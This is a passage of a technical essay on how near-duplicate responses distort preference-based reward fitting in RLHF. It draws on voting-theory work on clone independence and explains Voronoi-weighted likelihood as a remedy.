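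The nested logit model, which McFadden and others developed in the 1970s, groups similar options, such as the two buses. The chooser first decides between car and bus, then picks a colour if they chose the bus. A parameter $\mu$ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the options within a group are, and the car's share in this example is $1/(1+2^{\mu})$. This share is 33% at $\mu = 1$, as in Luce's model, 41% at $\mu = 0.5$, and approaches 50% as $\mu$ approaches zero. The analyst has to decide beforehand which options belong together. In the model Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer proposed in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014), the chooser first draws an attribute at random and then picks an option that has it. Adding a second bus with the same attributes as the first does not make the chooser more likely to draw "bus".

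### Three-way choices in RLHF

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) brought this older problem to language models. In its version of the bus example, the three messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet. Under Luce's formula, adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" reduces the share of "dog" from a half to a third.

Their main model has two types of annotator and two categories of message. Type 1 makes up 60% of the population and wants a message from category 1, while type 2 wants one from category 2. Neither type cares which message it gets within a category. If everyone chooses from the same three messages, two from category 1 and one from category 2, the majority splits its votes and the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A model that obeys Luce's axiom matches these shares by giving the minority's message a reward ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than the others.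 If annotators instead compare one message from each category, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the majority's message gets a reward ln(3/2), or 0.41, higher than the minority's.

The two types of annotator disagree strongly, but their pairwise win rates are 50% within a category and 60% across categories, which a single Bradley–Terry–Luce model fits exactly. Adding copies therefore does not affect a pairwise fit in this population. Disagreement among annotators can cause a misfit but does not always do so.

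Xu and colleagues also prove how large a majority has to be. Suppose that a fraction $\zeta$ of the messages on offer belong to category 1 and each annotator chooses among $k$ messages, with $k$ at least 3. With enough data, the trained language model produces only category 2 if the share of type 1 is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k} .$$

For three-way choices, the threshold simplifies to $(1+\zeta)/3$. If 80% of the messages belong to category 1, a majority of less than 60% loses. With four-way choices, the threshold rises to 66%. In pairwise choices ($k = 2$), the threshold is one half for every $\zeta$, so the majority wins however many versions of its message there are.

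They tested this on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each choice instead contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the model gave the GPT-3.5 answers higher rewards. This is expected, because the three similar GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The test used only one question and simulated annotators, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs. Developers can avoid the problem by splitting longer rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

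### What should the fit recover?

When a fit must compromise, an obvious target is the mean reward, the average over annotators of the score each gives a response. Shirali and colleagues argue for this target by noting that choices reveal each annotator type's scores only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining types should rank responses in the same order whatever the constants are. They show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores do this. Ranking responses by the score the least satisfied type gives them fails, for example, because adding 10 to one type's scores can change which type is least satisfied. Weighting every annotator equally then gives the mean reward.

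Pairwise data cannot recover the mean, however. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues rests on two populations in which $a$ wins a third of the time but the mean gaps differ. To see why the difference has no limit, let half the annotators in the second population prefer $b$ at odds of $\kappa$ to 1. The other half must then choose $a$ with probability

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{1+\kappa} .$$

As $\kappa$ grows, this probability approaches 2/3, so the second half's preference for $a$ never exceeds ln 2. The first half's preference for $b$ is ln $\kappa$, so the mean gap in favour of $b$ is at least $(\ln \kappa - \ln 2)/2$, which grows without bound. Both populations produce the same data, so any method returns the same answer for both, and its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between their mean gaps.

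It may be impossible to learn even the order of the mean rewards. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer $a$ at odds of a million to one and 70% prefer $b$ at odds of 20 to 1. Response $a$ again wins about a third of comparisons ($0.3 + 0.7/21$), but its mean reward is higher by about 2.05. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the order of the means from anonymous comparisons, for any continuous model of choice with at least two responses and two types of annotator.

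Comparisons between machines lose information in a similar way. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a robot control program that succeeds completely on 70% of its runs and fails on the rest, and another with an average score of 0.85. The first has the lower average but wins about 70% of comparisons against both the second and a third program, so a Bradley–Terry ranking puts it first, with growing confidence as data accumulate. If the second program scored a steady 0.85 and the third a steady 0.6, adding one copy of the third would move the second to the top, where its average score belongs, but only by accident.

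A ranking can be resistant to copies and still disagree with the mean scores. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the last third slightly prefer medium. The medium summary has the lowest mean score, 1.0 against 1.33 for each of the others, but it is chosen over each of them 50.3% of the time, and a standard fit ranks it first. It has a higher win rate than the others against every summary, so it stays first no matter how many copies are added.

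More data from each annotator would help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when the same person compares the same two models several times on the same task. If $p$ is the person's chance of choosing the first model, the gap between the two scores is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k} .$$

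The chance that the first model wins $k$ times in a row is $p^k$, so $k$ repeated comparisons suffice to estimate the term with $p^k$. A single comparison gives only the first term, $2p - 1$, which is the win rate on another scale. Aiyer and Shao prove that a number of repetitions proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$ is necessary and sufficient to rank the models correctly, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two models' average utilities. Their proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, which seems doubtful for someone who remembers their last answer. Repeated comparisons by the same person are also rare. A dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

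### How much average welfare is lost?

Since no method can always find the response with the highest mean, recent work asks how far short of it a method can fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put every user's utility between 0 and 1 and let a user choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

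$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}} .$$

The bound is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, where a user facing the largest possible gap picks the better response 73% of the time. It rises to 2.53 at $\beta = 5$, where that user picks the better response 99.3% of the time. Consistent users make the problem harder because their choices show which response they prefer but reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

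For large $\beta$, the distortion of standard fits is at least twice this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count has a distortion of at least about $\beta$ and at most of order $\beta^2$. The same bounds therefore apply to a standard fit when the developer uses its top response. Nash learning from human feedback attains the limit by choosing a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average.

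These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. With Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28. A method that could treat groups differently reduced it to 1.08.

In RLHF, developers usually keep the trained language model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues find that, under such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this growth to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the original model tends to write. They prove that if there is no mismatch and rewards are capped, the distortion is at most proportional to $\beta$, which is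 the best possible bound apart from a constant factor.

Near-duplicates create such a mismatch if someone adds them to the comparison data while the model still produces that answer as rarely as before. If the copies appear because the model often repeats itself, the data match its output and there is no mismatch. One added copy in a set of three is far from the extreme mismatch that *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* associates with severe losses, but it is enough to change the winner in the three-type example, where the mean rewards of $a$ and $b$ differ by only 0.23.

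## What does voting theory require when candidates are duplicated?

Voting theory requires that the number of copies of a candidate on the ballot not affect the result, except that one copy may win in place of another. The Borda count fails this requirement, and so does the standard fit, which ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. Some other voting rules meet the requirement, but it can't carry over unchanged to reward models, because annotators don't rank every response and near-duplicates are rarely exact copies.

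### Clones on a ballot

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) defines clones by how voters rank them. A group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two members or tied with any member. Voters may disagree about the order within the set, and one voter can rank the whole set first while another ranks it last.

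A voting rule is independent of clones if two conditions hold whenever there is a set of clones on the ballot:

1. A member of the set wins if and only if some member also wins when one of the clones drops out.
2. A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate also wins when one of the clones drops out.

If $x$ and $x'$ are clones of each other, with no other clones, and $x$ wins, then $x'$ must win when $x$ drops out. With more clones, the win may pass to any of them, but not to a candidate outside the group.

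In the three-type example without noise, the rankings are $a, b, c$; $c, a, b$; and $b, c, a$. No two candidates are clones at first, because for every pair, some voters rank the third candidate in between. Once a copy of $c$ is added, the two versions of $c$ are clones, so the Borda count's switch from $a$ to $b$ violates the condition on outsiders.

### How clones change a result

When Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, and he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to divide her support. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. Suppose that the full rankings were these:

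| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Tideman | Charlotte | Michelle |
| 12 | Michelle | Charlotte | Tideman |
| 11 | Charlotte | Michelle | Tideman |

Michelle and Charlotte are then clones. Under plurality voting, where only first choices count, Tideman wins, but without Charlotte he loses to Michelle by 23 votes to 13. This effect, called vote splitting, hurts the side with more candidates. It may have decided Oregon's 1934 election for governor, which a Democrat won with 116,677 votes while two Republicans received 95,519 and 86,923.

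The Borda count has the opposite fault. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters prefer $x$ to $y$, so $x$ wins by 60 points to 40. The supporters of $y$ then nominate $y'$, whom every voter ranks just below $y$:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $x$ | $y$ | $y'$ |
| 40 | $y$ | $y'$ | $x$ |

Every voter now gives $y$ a point for ranking above $y'$, but only 60 give $x$ a point for ranking above $y'$. The totals are 120 for $x$, 140 for $y$ and 40 for $y'$, so $y$ wins. Even if 90% of voters preferred $x$, nine such clones would be enough to make $y$ win.

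This trick depends on the voters agreeing that $y$ is better than $y'$. If half of each group preferred $y'$ to $y$, the two clones would get 90 points each and $x$ would still win with 120. Adding more clones of this kind would never put $y$ ahead.

Near-duplicates in a reward fit resemble these evenly matched clones. If every annotator scores the original 0.05 higher than the copy, ranked ballots would show a unanimous preference, but under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model the original wins only 51.2% of comparisons with the copy. Adding many slightly worse versions of one's own answer to a preference dataset therefore helps that answer much less than it would in a Borda election.

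Clones can also change which outsider wins, an effect known as crowding. Copeland's rule scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses. Take the three-type rankings again, and let half the voters prefer $c$ to its clone $c'$ and half prefer $c'$:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | $a$, then $b$, then $c$ and $c'$ |
| 30 | $c$ and $c'$, then $a$, then $b$ |
| 30 | $b$, then $c$ and $c'$, then $a$ |

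Without $c'$, each candidate has one win and one loss, so all three tie. With $c'$, $b$ has two wins and one loss, $a$ has one win and two losses, and the clones $c$ and $c'$ each have one win, one loss and a tie with each other. Now $b$ wins, although no voter has changed their mind about $a$, $b$ or $c$.

### Rules that pass

Tideman examined 13 existing rules, and only two were independent of clones. One declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top. The other is the alternative vote, now often called instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. In the treasurer election, Charlotte is eliminated first and her 11 votes pass to Michelle, who wins 23 to 13, just as she would have without Charlotte. In general, an eliminated clone's votes go to the other clones as long as any remain. The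 last clone therefore has the same votes it would have had if the other clones had never run, which proves that instant runoff is independent of clones when there are no ties.

Instant runoff can eliminate a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Tideman proposed ranked pairs, which avoids this fault and builds a ranking from head-to-head majorities, starting with the largest. It was independent of clones except in some cases with ties. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed these exceptions with a special tie-breaking rule. Schulze's rule, which compares chains of head-to-head wins, is also independent of clones.

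Some rules can work with two clones but fail with three. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Of two clones, at least one does not lose to the other, so its worst defeat stays the same when the other enters the election. But three clones can defeat one another in a circle. In one of Tideman's examples with 27 voters, $w$, $x$ and $y$ are clones, and each beats $z$ by three votes. Among the clones, $w$ beats $x$ by nine votes, $x$ beats $y$ by 13 and $y$ beats $w$ by five. Minimax elects $z$, whose worst defeat is by three votes. If $w$ drops out, $x$ is unbeaten and wins.

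A stricter requirement is that removing any losing candidate should leave the winner unchanged. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) calls this independence of losers and describes it as the single-winner version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Luce's axiom is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns the odds with which one person chooses.) No rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can satisfy this requirement. In the three-type cycle, if the rule elects $a$, removing $b$ leaves $a$ against $c$, and $c$ wins. The same argument works if the rule elects $b$ or $c$.

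Independence of clones allows these reversals because the cycle contains no clones. For rules that do not depend on candidates' names, it is also strictly weaker than independence of losers. Suppose such a rule is independent of losers, and $x$ wins an election in which $x'$ is its only clone. Removing the loser $x'$ leaves $x$ the winner. Removing $x$ instead leaves the same ballots as removing $x'$, but with $x'$ in place of $x$, so $x'$ must win, as independence of clones requires.

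### Cloning as a strategy

*Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2011) studies cloning as a tool for a campaign manager. In one example, a website asks customers to vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty percent prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony. Everybody votes for Nikon, so Nikon wins. If the list has two similar Sony models, Sony's supporters vote for both instead, and each Sony gets 60% while Nikon gets only 40%.

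In this model, the manager can replace any candidate with several clones, which every voter ranks as a block. The manager can't control the order within the block, so the model assumes that each voter orders the clones at random. Cloning is *q-successful* if the manager's candidate was not winning before and that candidate, or one of its clones, wins afterwards with probability at least $q$. A cautious manager wants $q = 1$, so that cloning succeeds however the voters order the clones. The weakest requirement is that cloning succeeds for at least one combination of the voters' orders.

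Suppose a manager in the treasurer election wants Charlotte to win under plurality and adds one clone each of Tideman and Michelle. Charlotte keeps her 11 votes and comes first, alone or tied, unless one version of Tideman gets at least 12 of his 13 votes or one version of Michelle gets all 12 of hers. The chance of success is 99.6%, although Charlotte came last in the original election. Adding more clones cannot make success certain, because all of Tideman's voters might prefer the same version of him.

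Elkind and colleagues also give each clone a price and ask how hard it is to compute the cheapest cloning strategy that works. They concede that recruiting a sufficiently similar person to run for office may be difficult. Cloning is much easier when software agents vote on joint plans, since any agent can propose minor variations of a plan. Answers written by language models are similarly easy to vary.

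In *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences* (2012), the same three researchers represent all the clone sets in an election with a single PQ-tree, whose leaves are the candidates. Each clone set consists of the leaves below one branching point, or below a run of neighbouring branches where the order is fixed. One clone set can contain others. If every voter ranks $x, y, z$ consecutively, in that order or in reverse, then $\{x, y\}$, $\{y, z\}$ and $\{x, y, z\}$ are clone sets, but $\{x, z\}$ is not.

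### Which of the clones should win?

Composition consistency, which Laffond, Lainé and Laslier studied in 1996, is stronger than independence of clones and also determines which clone should win. It requires the full election to have the same winner as a two-stage election. The first stage treats each clone set as a single candidate and selects the winning set. The second stage is a separate election among the members of that set, using the same voters' rankings of them.

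Instant runoff meets the weaker requirement but not this one. In the treasurer election, it eliminates Charlotte and elects Michelle. All 13 of Tideman's voters prefer Charlotte to Michelle, but instant runoff never counts those preferences because Tideman stays in the race until the end. If he dropped out, Charlotte would beat Michelle 24 to 12, so which clone wins depends on whether Tideman, who is not a clone, runs. Ranked pairs elects Charlotte in both cases because she beats each of the others head to head.

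For reward models, the order of two near-duplicates matters less than their effect on the other responses. Annotators score near-duplicates almost equally, so a developer loses little if the wrong one comes first.

### Candidates who are almost clones

Two candidates are not clones if even one voter ranks someone else between them. Delemazure therefore uses two measures of how close two candidates are to being clones. The first, $\alpha$, is the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other, and the second, $\beta$, is the average number of candidates voters rank between them. True clones have $\alpha = \beta = 0$. If 99 of 100 voters rank two candidates together and the other voter ranks 50 candidates between them, $\alpha$ is only 0.01 but $\beta$ is 0.5.

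Low values of $\alpha$ don't always mean that candidates are similar. With $m$ candidates, $\alpha$ averages $(m-2)/m$ over all pairs, however the voters rank them. In the three-type cycle, $\alpha$ is 0.3 for $a$ and $b$, 0.3 for $b$ and $c$, and 0.4 for $a$ and $c$, which average one third. With four candidates, the average is one half, so there is always a pair that at least half of the voters rank next to each other.

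Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can extend Tideman's conditions to pairs with small positive $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Suppose that 101 voters rank three candidates as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| 50 | $c$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| 1 | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ |

All but one voter rank $a$ and $b$ together, so $\alpha$ is about 0.01. If $a$ wins, then $b$ should win when $a$ drops out, but $c$ beats $b$ by 51 votes to 50. If the rule instead elects $b$ or $c$, which are true clones, removing the winner leaves the other to lose to $a$ by one vote.

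Near-clones are hard to handle because an election's winner can't change slightly. When the top candidates are nearly tied, one vote can decide the election, and that vote may come from the only voter who ranks another candidate between two near-clones.

Delemazure also tries a weaker requirement, that it must be possible to remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing the result. With three candidates and no ties, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always meet it, and instant runoff meets it up to $\alpha = 1/3$. With four or more candidates, all three rules can fail however small $\alpha$ is. In one such election with 405 voters, all but four rank $a$ and $b$ next to each other, and instant runoff elects $a$. If either $a$ or $b$ drops out, candidate $d$ wins by 203 votes to 202.

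Delemazure examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, using only complete rankings, and found no true clones but many near-clones. Of the pairs with $\alpha$ up to 0.2, 99.4% came from the same party. In a second dataset, which is closer to preference data for chatbots, the five people in each of 2,581 groups ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. In 36.5% of the groups, at least one pair of statements were clones, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. Similar texts explain only part of this difference, since many groups also largely agreed on the ranking.

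For pairs with $\alpha$ above zero but no higher than 0.2, Delemazure checked how often the result survived the removal of a near-clone:

| Rule | Model-written statements | Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 73% | 84% |

Rules that are independent of true clones also do better with near-clones, though without a guarantee. With true clones among the statements, the Borda count passed for 91% of pairs. The paper's caption describes these rates as failure rates, but they must be pass rates, because instant runoff, which is independent of true clones, scores 1 on them.

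### From ballots to rewards

In a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues proposed independence of clones as a goal for learning from human feedback. As Procaccia and colleagues report, their reason was that a chatbot's responses may be very similar to one another. Procaccia and colleagues then turned the proposal into a formal requirement, which differs from Tideman's in four respects:

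| | Voting | Reward fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Each voter's full ranking | Noisy choices between pairs |
| Clones | Adjacent on every ballot | Same or nearby embeddings |
| What must stay stable | The winner, up to a swap between clones | Every response's reward |
| Where it applies | Any set of ballots | Representative datasets |

Adjacency is not very useful with pairwise data. Most annotators see only a few pairs, and noise can separate even identical responses. In the three-type example, a type 1 annotator picks $b$ over $c$ with probability 10/11. If the same annotator compares $b$ with two identical versions of $c$, $b$ has a 16.5% chance of beating one and losing to the other, which would put $b$ between them.

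Embeddings are closer to Tideman's original idea. He defined clones by their adjacent rankings because one would expect such rankings if the clones lay arbitrarily close together in a "shared perceptual space". An embedding gives each response a position in such a space, but the positions are computed by a program rather than taken from the voters. If the embedding places an English answer far from its French translation, the two are not near-duplicates under the new definition, even if every annotator scores them equally. Adding the translation may then change the rewards of other responses without violating the requirement.

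For the exact version, take any set of responses $M$ and add a response $x'$ with the same embedding as some $x$ in $M$. Let $\hat r$ be the rewards that a method fits to a representative dataset over $M$, and $\hat r'$ the rewards that it fits to a representative dataset over $M \cup \{x'\}$. Exact independence of clones requires

$$\hat r'(x') = \hat r'(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat r'(y) = \hat r(y) \ \text{ for every } y \in M .$$

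Robustness to approximate clones, the requirement that the standard fit failed earlier, replaces these equalities with tolerances. In symbols, for every $M$ and every $\delta > 0$ there must be an $\epsilon > 0$ such that, whenever $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of some $x \in M$,

$$|\hat r'(x') - \hat r'(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |\hat r'(y) - \hat r(y)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } y \in M .$$

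The approximate version implies the exact one. An exact clone is within every distance $\epsilon > 0$ of the original, so the changes it causes are smaller than every $\delta > 0$ and must therefore be zero.

Because of the order of the quantifiers, the distance $\epsilon$ may depend on $M$ as well as on $\delta$, so a method can satisfy the definition even if it tolerates only extremely close copies in some collections. The definition also guarantees little when someone adds a thousand variants at a fixed distance, because each addition creates a new collection with its own $\epsilon$, which may be smaller than the previous one.

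Procaccia and colleagues call stability of the rewards a stronger requirement than stability of the winner. This is true of the exact version, but in the approximate version two responses whose rewards differ by less than $2\delta$ can still change places, because one may rise by $\delta$ while the other falls by $\delta$. This allowance makes the requirement achievable, because a fitted reward can change slightly when the data change slightly, whereas Delemazure's 101-voter election has to switch from one winner to another. Delemazure suggests a similar approach for elections, in which a rule picks the winner partly at random and a near-clone may change each candidate's chance of winning only slightly.

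### Why merging duplicates is not enough

Merging responses with identical embeddings, and giving each of them the merged response's reward, satisfies the exact version of the requirement. Exact clones have the same win rates in a representative dataset, so the merged data are the same as if nobody had added the copy. The analyst has to average the clones' win rates, because adding up their comparisons would affect the fit in the same way as keeping the copy.

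Identifying near-duplicates requires a threshold, and Procaccia and colleagues remark that preprocessing with a threshold can't make the standard fit robust, because the definition of robustness must hold for every $\delta$. A threshold of zero misses every inexact copy of $c$, so $b$ can still overtake $a$.

With a positive threshold, the analyst also merges responses that annotators can tell apart. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie within the threshold, $x$ beats a third response $z$ 60% of the time, and $y$ beats $z$ 50% of the time. The merged response beats $z$ 55% of the time, and with a negligible penalty its reward is 0.10. If someone adds a copy of $x$, the merged win rate becomes the average of 60%, 60% and 50%, or 56.7%, and the reward rises to 0.13. With many copies, the reward approaches 0.20. Moving the copy closer to $x$ doesn't reduce the shift, which comes from the difference between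 $x$ and $y$. A smaller threshold reduces the possible shift but never to zero, so some $\delta$ always rules out the shift. If all annotators share the same scores, which this example allows, the standard fit without merging would have predicted every win rate correctly.

A threshold also treats similar cases very differently. If it is 0.05, a copy at distance 0.049 joins the original, while one at 0.051 counts as a full extra response. Tideman objected to a similar remedy for elections, in which officials would first look for clones, hold a contest among them and keep only the winner. This could make any voting rule independent of clones, but a tiny change in the votes could decide whether the officials found any, giving the boundaries between outcomes what he called "ragged edges".

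The analyst can fix the averaging problem by making $x$ and its copy share the weight that $x$ had alone, rather than counting every member of a merged group equally. Then $y$ keeps its half of the weight, and the merged win rate stays at 55%. When responses can share weight this way, the analyst no longer needs a threshold to decide which of them belong together.

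## How does weighting the likelihood by similarity work?

The weighted fit lets near-duplicates share the influence that one response would have had alone. Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight that is small when similar responses are present, and multiply each pair's term in the likelihood by both responses' weights. A near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, so the averages that determine the other rewards barely change. Their main theorem is that the weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates. One step of the published proof fails, but a shorter argument proves the theorem and also gives a bound on how far the rewards can move.

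### Voronoi weights

The weights depend on a space $S$ of possible responses, a region of the embedding space that the developer chooses. The region must have a finite volume $|S|$, an assumption that Procaccia and colleagues added in the ICML version. Each point of $S$ belongs to the nearest response in the dataset, and the points that belong to one response form its Voronoi cell. The Voronoi weight of a response is its cell's share of the whole volume:

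$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\int_S \frac{\mathbf 1[x \in N(z)]}{|N(z)|}\,dz ,$$

where $N(z)$ is the set of responses nearest to the point $z$. This set usually has one member. Exact clones are equally near to every point, so the denominator divides their cell equally among them. The weights always sum to 1.

Suppose $S$ is the line segment from 0 to 1, with responses at 0.2 and 0.6. The boundary between their cells is at 0.4, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Adding a near-duplicate at 0.62 creates a boundary at 0.61. The response at 0.2 keeps its weight of 0.4, while the other two have weights of 0.21 and 0.39, which sum to the original 0.6.

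Exact volumes are impractical to compute when embeddings have many dimensions, so Procaccia and colleagues drew 100,000 random points from $S$ and counted how many fell nearest to each response. This estimates a weight of 0.025 with a standard error of about 0.0005. A response whose true weight is far below 1 in 100,000 will probably receive no points and so drop out of the fit.

### A near-duplicate on the unit square

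In Procaccia and colleagues' example, $S$ is the unit square and the responses lie at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The cell of (1,0) is the lower right quarter of the square, so its weight is 0.25. By symmetry, the other two responses get 0.375 each. Procaccia and colleagues then add a near-duplicate of (1,1) at (0.9,1). The last column of the table gives the weights for a closer near-duplicate, calculated from the definition.

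| Response | Original set | With (0.9,1) | With (0.99,1) instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 | 0.371 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.249 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Near-duplicate | | 0.395 | 0.377 |
| (1,1) and near-duplicate together | 0.375 | 0.420 | 0.380 |

Most of the weight of (0.9,1) comes from (1,1), which keeps only a strip 0.05 wide and 0.5 high. The near-duplicate also takes 0.035 from (0,0) and 0.010 from (1,0), because it is slightly closer to some of their points than (1,1) is. The total weight taken from these two responses shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance between the near-duplicate and (1,1), from 0.045 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.005 at a distance of 0.01.

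Voronoi weights divide the pair's combined weight very unevenly, which is one objection to them. The uneven split has little effect on the rewards, because they depend almost entirely on the combined weight.

### The weighted objective

The weighted fit is the set of rewards that minimizes

$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p_D(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2 .$$

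Each pair's term is multiplied by two weights, and each penalty term by one. On the square, the factor for the comparison between (0,0) and (1,0) is 0.375 × 0.25, or 0.094, before the near-duplicate is added. The factor for the comparison between (1,1) and (0.9,1) is only 0.025 × 0.395, or 0.01. A developer who works with individual choices instead of win rates would also divide each pair's term by the number of choices for that pair.

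To see why this arrangement works, suppose that $x$ and $x'$ are exact clones with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the same reward. Their comparisons with a third response $y$ have the same win rates, so together they contribute the same as a single response with weight $w_1 + w_2$:

$$w_1\,w(y) + w_2\,w(y) = (w_1 + w_2)\,w(y).$$

The penalty terms also add up correctly, since $w_1 r^2 + w_2 r^2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,r^2$. The comparison between the clones adds only a constant. The fit therefore gives the same rewards as if one response had the clones' combined weight, however unevenly that weight is split between them.

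This holds only if the penalty is weighted. With an unweighted penalty, the data would offset the penalty much less for a clone with weight 0.025 than for one with weight 0.395, so the fit would shrink the first clone's reward further towards zero, even though annotators cannot tell the two apart.

### Ranking by weighted average win rate

The balance equation for the standard fit came from setting the derivative of the objective to zero. The same steps work here. Each opponent $y$ of $x$ now contributes $w(x)w(y)$ times the difference between the fitted and observed win rates, and the penalty contributes $\lambda w(x) r(x)$. Dividing by $w(x)$ and including $x$ as its own opponent, with a win rate of one half, gives

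$$\sum_y w(y)\,p_D(x \succ y) = \sum_y w(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \lambda\, r(x).$$

The left side is the weighted average win rate of $x$, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response, as in the standard fit. The weighted fit therefore ranks responses by weighted average win rate, as Procaccia and colleagues prove.

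The factor $w(x)$ in front of the equation cancels. A response with a tiny weight has little influence on the other responses' rewards, but its own reward still depends on how it compares with all of them. So (1,1) gets a reward close to that of (0.9,1), even though it has only a sixteenth of that response's weight.

If we multiply each response's equation by its weight and add the equations, the win rates cancel in pairs. This leaves $\sum_x w(x) r(x) = 0$, so the weighted average of the rewards is zero. In the standard fit, the unweighted average is zero instead, which is why adding a copy could shift all the rewards without changing the gaps between them. In the weighted fit, the copy shares its original's weight, so adding it no longer causes this shift.

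### The three-type example again

In the three-type example, adding a copy of $c$ to the standard fit moved $b$ ahead of $a$. Now suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ have equal Voronoi weights, as they would if they lay at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 on a line segment of length 1. An exact copy of $c$ splits $c$'s weight of 1/3 equally with it, so $a$ and $b$ keep weights of 1/3 each, while $c$ and its copy get 1/6 each.

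| Fit | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no copy | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.470 | $a$ |
| Standard, with a copy of $c$ | 0.510 | 0.535 | 0.478 | $b$ |
| Weighted, no copy | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.470 | $a$ |
| Weighted, with a copy of $c$ | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.470 | $a$ |

The table shows the average win rates, which are weighted when the fit is weighted. Adding the copy doesn't change the weighted averages, so $a$ stays first and the rewards stay the same.

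An inexact copy can shift the weights slightly. Suppose $a$ is at (0,0), $b$ at (1,0) and $c$ at (1,1) on the unit square, and annotators score a near-duplicate of $c$ at (0.9,1) exactly as they score $c$. Adding the near-duplicate changes the weighted average win rate of $a$ from 0.516 to 0.513 and that of $b$ from 0.500 to 0.511, so $a$ narrowly stays first. It loses the lead once versions of $c$ hold more than 42.5% of the weight, and here they hold 42.0%. In the standard fit, the same threshold applies to their share of the dataset.

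A near-duplicate at (0.8,1) would bring the combined weight to 45.6%, and $b$ would win. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees stability only for sufficiently close copies. The order that the weighted fit preserves can also differ from the standard fit's order. If $c$ were alone in a large part of the space, its weight could exceed 42.5% without any copies, and $b$ would already rank first.

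### Do equal weights return the standard fit?

Procaccia and colleagues state that the weighted and standard fits are equivalent when all $m$ responses have the same weight, $1/m$, because one objective is then a scaled version of the other. Substituting $1/m$ shows that this is not quite true. The weighted objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[-\sum_{x,y} p_D(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda m}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2\right].$$

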